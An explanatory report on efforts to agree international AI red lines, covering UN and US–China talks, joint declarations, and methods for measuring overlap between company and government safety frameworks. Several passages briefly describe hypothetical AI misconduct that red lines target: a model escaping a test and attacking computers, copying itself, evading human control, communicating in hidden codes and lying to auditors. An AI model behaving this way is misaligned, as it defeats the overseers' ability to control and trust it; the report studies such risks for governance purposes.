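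A day earlier, at the close of a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres had asked for a framework within a year. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), the summit's text, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urges investment in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of computing power. For the many countries with no frontier developer to restrain, access to AI may be at least as urgent as limits on it.

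Governments will almost certainly miss the Global Call's end-of-2026 deadline for agreeing on red lines. Guterres's request extends to late 2027. The campaign's organisers had a lesser aim of at least starting treaty talks this year, which also looks unlikely. The closest effort is the Call for Control, whose signatories want only to explore creating an institution. They could still announce negotiations in December, but there is little sign that they will.

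### The United States and China

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September. According to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Bessent later said that the dialogue had begun (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 11 November 2026). The governments also plan to exchange best practices for testing advanced models (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026).

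These are all procedures, and the two countries have not announced a joint limit on what a model may do or be able to do, beyond their 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons. An alert channel could still prevent a crisis. If an American model escaped from a test and attacked Chinese computers, a quick call might persuade Beijing that the US government had not ordered the attack.

The official American and Chinese accounts use different names for the subject. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese State Council wrote "AI" in both places, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the American term.

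Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so the two governments probably mean the same thing. But researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability. An official who read the American text that way could conclude that the escape of a current model did not require an alert, while a Chinese official, whose text says "AI", would expect one. At the Security Council, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents, which would settle questions like this.

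### What a shared signature proves

Parties that disagree can sign the same vague statement because each reads its own position into it. The signatories of the Call for Control insist that AI remain under human control. Russia also told the Security Council that human control comes first, so it could probably sign that sentence. But Russia and the signatories disagree about who would check, because Russia wants each state to decide on its own controls, while the signatories want to explore an international institution.

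One way to look beyond the wording of these statements is to ask what the signatories would have to do in a specific case. For example, a developer's tests might show that its new model could guide a biology graduate through making a known pathogen.

| Joint text | What the signatories would have to do about the model |
|---|---|
| Seoul, companies | Add safeguards or hold the model back, if it is over the threshold the company set for itself |
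| Seoul, ministers | Nothing about this model; they promised to work on thresholds |
| Call for Control | Nothing yet; states might meet if the proposed institution existed and had a threshold for this |
| Paris declaration | Disclose the known risk and be able to shut the model down; follow national standards, where there are any |
| US–China incident channel | Probably nothing, unless somebody used the model or it escaped |

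Only the companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to anything that could stop this model, and two of them could make opposite decisions about it without either breaking its promise. Signing the same statement is therefore good evidence that the parties take a danger seriously and accept some procedure for dealing with it, but poor evidence that they would stop at the same point.

A party can also want much more than the statement it signs. AI Safety Connect is on Canada's list of supporters of the Paris declaration, though less than two months earlier it had called for international thresholds and an authority to verify them. It presumably thought a weak text was better than none. A joint statement tends to record the most that all its signatories would accept.

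### What a missing signature proves

According to the Finnish and Dutch lists, only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both the Call for Control and the Paris declaration. Germany, Spain and Singapore are among the 15 countries that signed the Call but not the declaration. Their not signing the declaration doesn't show that they dropped their support for mandatory testing in the seven weeks between the two.

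France, Japan and the United Kingdom did not sign the Call in September but did sign in Paris. Stanciuc reported that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said in the week of the Call that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's G20 presidency. A government may well prefer to sign a text that it has shaped itself.

Governments can also refuse to sign the same statement for different reasons. Britain and the United States declined to sign the statement from the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Britain complained that the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not do enough on national security, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, while many observers attributed the American refusal to the text's language on diversity and inclusivity. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggested that Britain's refusal could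 be a sign of continued commitment to AI safety.

The four most prominent absentees from Paris therefore need separate explanations. The United States has at least made its general position public. It opposes global governance of AI, and Kratsios told the Security Council that rapid progress was no reason to pause. The US government objects mainly to international authority over AI and is not indifferent to the dangers, since in June it forced two of Anthropic's models offline over a security risk.

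China's absence must mean something different, because China called for shared global governance at the Security Council (*UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, The News International, 2026). It may have objected to the wording or the hosts, or may prefer to work through the UN, where every state has a seat. It probably did not object to the choice of harms, because its own AI Safety Governance Framework already covers cyber attack, CBRN weapons and loss of control.

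Google and Meta both signed in Seoul, and both have since published thresholds more specific than anything in the Paris declaration. In 2025 Google signed the EU's Code of Practice, while Meta publicly refused. Meta might not have signed in Paris because it is more widely reluctant to sign up to European rules, but that would not explain why Google did not sign. Whatever its reason, Google's own thresholds show that it takes the dangers named in Paris seriously.

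## Methods for measuring overlap, and what comparisons have found

Signatures are a poor guide to where a government or company would stop, so researchers have to compare the texts that each has issued. Most have done this by counting subjects or procedures, which is quick but can make two texts look much more alike than they are.

### Overlap by cases

It is better to compare red lines by the cases they cover. A case is a concrete situation with a particular model, the people who can use it, what they or the model do, and what happens. Two red lines overlap if they have at least one case in common. One line is stricter than another if it covers every case the other covers and at least one more.

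The RAISE Act originally set its severity figure at 100 deaths or serious injuries, and now sets it at "more than 50". The current figure is stricter because any attack that crosses the original figure also crosses the current one, while an attack that kills 70 people crosses only the current one. Most pairs of thresholds cannot be ranked as clearly. For example, neither OpenAI's High level for cyber attack nor Google DeepMind's threshold is stricter than the other.

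The definition should count only cases that contain a single danger. A model that copied itself, helped someone make a nerve agent and lied to its auditors would cross nearly every red line, so if such cases counted, even lines on unrelated subjects would overlap.

Shared wording can mislead. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compared the Seoul commitments with the AI Safety Commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. The language is similar and sometimes identical, and both groups of companies promise to attack their own models to look for severe threats and to be open about the models' limits. But only the Seoul commitments are built around red lines and what a company does on reaching them, which is the most important difference for this comparison and one that a count of shared words would miss.

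Red lines can also overlap when their wording differs. California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice describe loss of control differently, but both would cover a case in which a model escaped and killed 60 people.

### Counting shared features

METR looked for nine elements in the policies of twelve developers. These are the counts in its December 2025 edition:

| Element | Policies that contain it |
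|---|---|
| Safeguards on release; accountability; a process for updates | 12 of 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Timing of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full ability | 7 |

Only six of the twelve developers had conditions for halting both development and release: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for halting release, and Magic and NVIDIA only for halting development. Anthropic has since dropped its general promise to pause.

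METR recorded whether each policy has thresholds, but not where they are set. Nine policies could set them at nine different points, and METR stresses that each policy is unique. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a table of developers' frameworks by risk domain, which has the same limit. Tables like these can show who covers a subject at all.

Other researchers have compared the frameworks with an outside standard. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) uses international standards for risk management. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looks for practices at leading companies that resemble the measures in the Code's third draft. Comparing twelve texts is easier with a fixed standard because each text needs only one comparison instead of eleven. But two developers can both satisfy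 a measure such as "define risk tiers" with tiers that have nothing in common.

CSIS compared nine texts: six bills from American states, the safety chapter of the EU Code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic for a transparency law. All nine include the same four measures: developers must have a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models' risks and reduce those risks. CSIS describes the texts as agreeing on how to govern but not on what to govern, since they differ on which companies and models they cover, which risks count and how bad a catastrophe has to be.

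The nine texts are not independent endorsements of those measures. CSIS points out that many of the same people and organisations worked on the texts. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported California's vetoed 2024 bill and then chaired a working group for the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani helped lead another of the Code's working groups and co-wrote the report Governor Newsom requested. The same few companies also lobbied on most of the texts.

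The American bills became more alike partly because they lost their most disputed clauses. California's 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. No newer bill in CSIS's comparison from California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes that requirement. New York also removed its ban on releasing high-risk models. A count of shared measures can therefore rise even as the bills place fewer limits on models.

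### The Athens workshop

Experts have also drawn up lists in person. The 76 experts who discussed red lines in London, at a meeting called the Athens Roundtable, came from 16 countries. The Future Society sorted their ideas into seven domains:

- manipulation, psychological exploitation and children's safety
- loss of control
- CBRN weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities
- AI control of critical infrastructure
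- autonomous weapons and military escalation
- human rights and justice.

The red lines under these headings are ideas that had notable support in group discussions. They "do not represent full consensus among participants", so citing them as lines that 76 experts endorsed would be wrong.

The Global Call's organisers reported six subjects from their own workshops. If manipulation and children's safety are counted separately, as they are on that list, the two lists share six subjects out of eight. This overlap is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because The Future Society helps run the Global Call and the London meeting built on that campaign.

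The specific red lines also match less closely than their headings. Participants in London discussed two red lines on cyber, one banning the release of models that can communicate in hidden codes and one keeping models without a rigorous security audit away from sensitive data and infrastructure. The Global Call's example concerns agents that can carry out attacks. If someone released, without controls, a model that could break into a power grid but could not communicate in hidden codes, the release would cross the Global Call's line but not the London line on codes.

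### Grading the frameworks

Some researchers grade safety frameworks instead of listing their contents. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers from the non-profit SaferAI scored the same twelve developers as METR, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%.

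Two frameworks can get the same grade by covering different things. xAI and NVIDIA both scored 16%, but xAI did better on identifying risks (22% to 14%) and analysing them (21% to 11%), while NVIDIA did better on reducing them (14% to 5%) and on governance (23% to 16%). The researchers also gave credit for having a commitment, regardless of its quality. They acknowledge that a developer could score well by defining a threshold too high to catch a dangerous model.

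They calculated that an imaginary company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, which is 20 points more than Anthropic, the highest-scoring real company. If the twelve frameworks had overlapped completely, the two scores would have been about the same. Other developers must therefore have made commitments that Anthropic had not made, or had made less fully.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has a wider scope, assessing nine companies with 37 indicators and a panel of seven experts. Average grades for safety frameworks ranged from B− for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai had published no framework, so a comparison of red lines in company frameworks cannot include them. The institute says these three companies' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation.

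Rankings depend on what the graders read. SaferAI's researchers placed Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, while the Future of Life Institute placed Google DeepMind higher. AI Lab Watch, another tracker, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI's researchers read only the companies' frameworks, while the others also considered evidence such as safety research and reports on individual models.

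### American and Chinese documents

For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues coded 44 documents in their original languages, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They picked out 430 passages and rated the two countries' agreement on each subject as strong if most or all of the passages matched, moderate if there were also key differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings.

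Agreement between the Chinese and American documents was strong on transparency and reliability, moderate on dangerous capabilities, and weak on privacy. Dangerous capabilities is the category closest to most red lines on frontier models, and within it the two countries were closest on CBRN weapons. Chinese documents expressed little concern about persuasion as a capability and some about self-replication, which American documents discussed much more.

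China and the United States both wanted developers to test models before release, so a table comparing their rules would show this as shared. But the Chinese tests focused more on politically sensitive content, while American developers tested for dangerous capabilities.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reviews further comparisons. In one, Wasil and Durgin collected public statements by Chinese and American leaders and found concern in both countries about loss of control and an intelligence explosion. In another, the AI Frontiers project saw the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests becoming more like American ones. The two countries' leaders seem to share more worries than commitments, which fits what happened in Seoul and Paris. The gap may have narrowed since Siddiqui and colleagues collected their documents in April 2024, because the Shanghai laboratory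 published its red lines more than a year later.

### A worked example

The Jaccard index expresses overlap as a number from 0 to 1. It divides the items that two lists share by all the items on either list:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

The table codes six texts for five broad harms. The coding is an illustration made for this comparison, not a published result. Where a text has several levels, the table shows the highest. A dash means the text has no line of its own on that harm.

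| Text | Weapons | Cyber attack | Loss of control | Automated AI research | Manipulation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS statement | Substantial help to anyone | Unsupervised attack with serious losses | Undue power seeking, unapproved copying | Self-improvement without human approval and help | – | Never allowed |
| EU Code of Practice | CBRN attacks become easier or worse | Large attacks become easier or worse | People cannot direct or stop the model | – | Distorted beliefs in large populations | Hold the model back while the developer finds the risk unacceptable |
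| California's SB 53 | Expert-level help; over 50 casualties or $1 billion | Unsupervised attack on the same scale | Evading control, with harm on the same scale | – | – | Follow own framework, report incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California | – | – | Follow own framework, report incidents |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Highly dangerous new threats | Unknown flaws across many critical systems, or new strategies | – | Full automation | – | Halt development until safeguards are specified |
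| Google DeepMind's framework | Severe added harm | Severe added harm | Undermining control despite monitoring | Full automation at similar cost | Severe added harm | Hold back release and some large internal uses |

In the first count, two texts match on a harm whenever both have a line on it. OpenAI's text has lines on three of the five harms and Google DeepMind's has lines on all five, so their score is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.60. The second count treats a harm, its trigger and its consequence as one item, and two items match only if all three parts do.

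| Pair | Broad harms | Full lines |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | 3/3 = 1.00 | 3/3 = 1.00 |
| EU Code and Google DeepMind | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0/9 = 0 |
| IDAIS and OpenAI | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0/7 = 0 |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0/8 = 0 |
| EU Code and OpenAI | 2/5 = 0.40 | 0/7 = 0 |
| Average of all 15 pairs | 0.68 | 0.07 |

The average falls by about nine tenths. The only full lines that match are those of California and New York.

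Some of this fall comes from the method, because an exact match on all three parts is hard to get. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have nearly the same trigger for automated research, but OpenAI would halt development while Google DeepMind would hold back release and large internal uses, so the pair scores zero. The full-line score also treats two thresholds as completely different if their wording differs, even if they would apply to mostly the same models.

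Testing the lines on cases avoids this problem. Here are four cases for OpenAI's High level for cyber attack and Google DeepMind's threshold, three of them from the earlier comparison of the two:

| Case | OpenAI's High | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| A model exploits common office software by itself, with modest losses | Crossed | Not crossed |
| The same model, once hospitals rely on that software and the added harm is severe | Crossed | Crossed |
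| A model breaks into a well-defended power grid by itself and does enormous damage | Crossed | Crossed |
| A model makes human hackers far more effective, with severe harm, but automates nothing | Unclear | Crossed |

The two lines share two of the four cases, or three if OpenAI's wording covers the last one, for a score of 0.50 or 0.75. Comparing only their headings would give a score of 1, since both concern cyber attack, and comparing their full wording would give 0. The case score is probably the fairest of the three, but it depends on who picks the cases. Adding ten more disasters like the power grid case would push it towards 1, even if neither company changed its wording. Cases that one line might cover and the other might not are more informative.

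The index also doesn't show which text covers more. SB 53 and Google DeepMind score only 0.60 on broad harms, although Google DeepMind has a line on every harm that SB 53 has. Dividing the number of shared harms by the length of the shorter list, instead of the combined one, gives 3 ÷ 3, or 1, which shows that the longer list includes everything on the shorter one.

### What can distort the score

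Overlap scores depend heavily on how finely the coder divides harms and consequences. METR lists automated AI research as a separate threat, while SaferAI's researchers treat it as an example of loss of control. Merging the two in the table above would raise the score for SB 53 and OpenAI on broad harms from 0.50 to 1. Finer divisions lower the scores. If New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents counts as a different consequence from California's, no matching lines remain. Ignoring triggers and sorting consequences into only "forbid", "hold back" and "document" gives an average score of 0.19. The remedy is to set the categories before reading the texts and to publish the score at more than one level of detail.

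Readers can easily mistake a dash in the table for permission. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no line on manipulation, but the company's usage policies ban some of it. Silence also differs from deliberate exclusion, as when Cohere says it leaves out nuclear and radiological risks and self-replication because it finds the research on them immature. Most developers give no such reasons. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining their exclusions. Anyone coding the documents should use separate marks for "allows", "excludes with reasons" and "silent", and check an issuer's other documents before marking it "silent". For Chinese companies, they should also check Chinese law, which is why the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation.

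Translation from Chinese creates false matches. The word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and Chinese regulators use it for political content as well as for accidents and attacks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) gives the example of a request for exchange programmes on Uyghur culture. The request is innocent by Western standards, but the sample questions for testing Chinese models put the subject under "undermining national unity". Translation can also hide real matches. A Chinese state think tank tested models for hazardous chemicals, which an American reader would look for under weapons, but filed them under "content security", which also covered gambling and pornography. Coders who read Chinese should work from the original and translate each category's definition as well as its heading. Comparing specific cases also helps, because it is easier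 to ask whether a model may answer a particular question than whether two words mean the same thing.

Comparisons often give texts with and without legal force equal weight. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, records the scientists' IDAIS statement as "enacted", although it binds nobody. Of the nine texts that CSIS compared, only three had become law. Siddiqui and colleagues were in places comparing the US government with Chinese firms, because about 85% of their American passages came from the executive branch and nearly half of their Chinese ones came from companies. A repeat of such a study should record each text's issuer and legal force and calculate separate scores. In the worked example, the only pair with matching lines is also the only pair of statutes.

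Coders disagree, often because the texts are unclear. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that many companies' thresholds do not specify whether a novice or an expert is using the model. In the worked example, a second coder might count the EU Code as having a red line on automated research, because it lists that ability among those developers should consider, and OpenAI as having one on loss of control, which it studies but has not set a threshold for. Changing those two cells out of 30 raises the average on broad harms from 0.68 to 0.77.

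Studies rarely show how large this problem is. Siddiqui and colleagues had two authors rate each overlap independently and settle differences by discussion, but published no measure of agreement. The Future of Life Institute publishes only the average of its reviewers' grades. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement by chance)

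Suppose two people each mark 22 of the 30 cells "yes" and agree on 26 cells, or 87%. They would agree on about 61% by chance (22/30 squared plus 8/30 squared), so kappa is only about 0.66. Publishing the disputed cells is at least as useful as reporting kappa, because readers can then judge those cells for themselves.

Finally, any comparison table goes out of date within months as the documents it covers are revised. METR's first edition, in August 2024, covered three developers. Its twelve-developer edition listed a cyber category for Anthropic, which the company dropped two months after that edition appeared. Stelling and colleagues used the third draft of the EU Code for their comparison, which they published in the same month as the Code's final version. The US half of Siddiqui and colleagues' study relied heavily on an executive order that President Trump has since rescinded.

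xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 left them out. A month earlier, the company had released Grok 4, whose cyber abilities exceeded the draft thresholds, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. A comparison table with only the latest wording would omit this change, so each entry needs a version and a date, and old entries should stay beside new ones.

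### A procedure for comparing two or more texts

1. Save a copy of each text and note its version, date, issuer and legal force.
2. Write down the list of harms before reading, in a coarse version and a fine one.
3. Split each red line into its five parts, from whom it binds to who enforces it. Keep the original wording, in the original language.
4. Mark gaps as "allows", "excludes with reasons", "silent" or "unclear", and look through the issuer's other documents before settling on "silent".
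5. Have a second person code the texts alone. Publish the level of agreement and the disputed cells.
6. Calculate the Jaccard index for broad harms and for full lines, with binding and voluntary texts apart. Check as well how much of the shorter list the longer one contains.
7. Write ten to twenty cases with one danger each, most of them near a threshold, and apply every text to every case. If one text catches all the cases that another does and more, it is probably the stricter of the two, at least until someone finds a case that it misses.
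8. Repeat steps 3 to 7 for any text that its issuer revises, and keep the old results.
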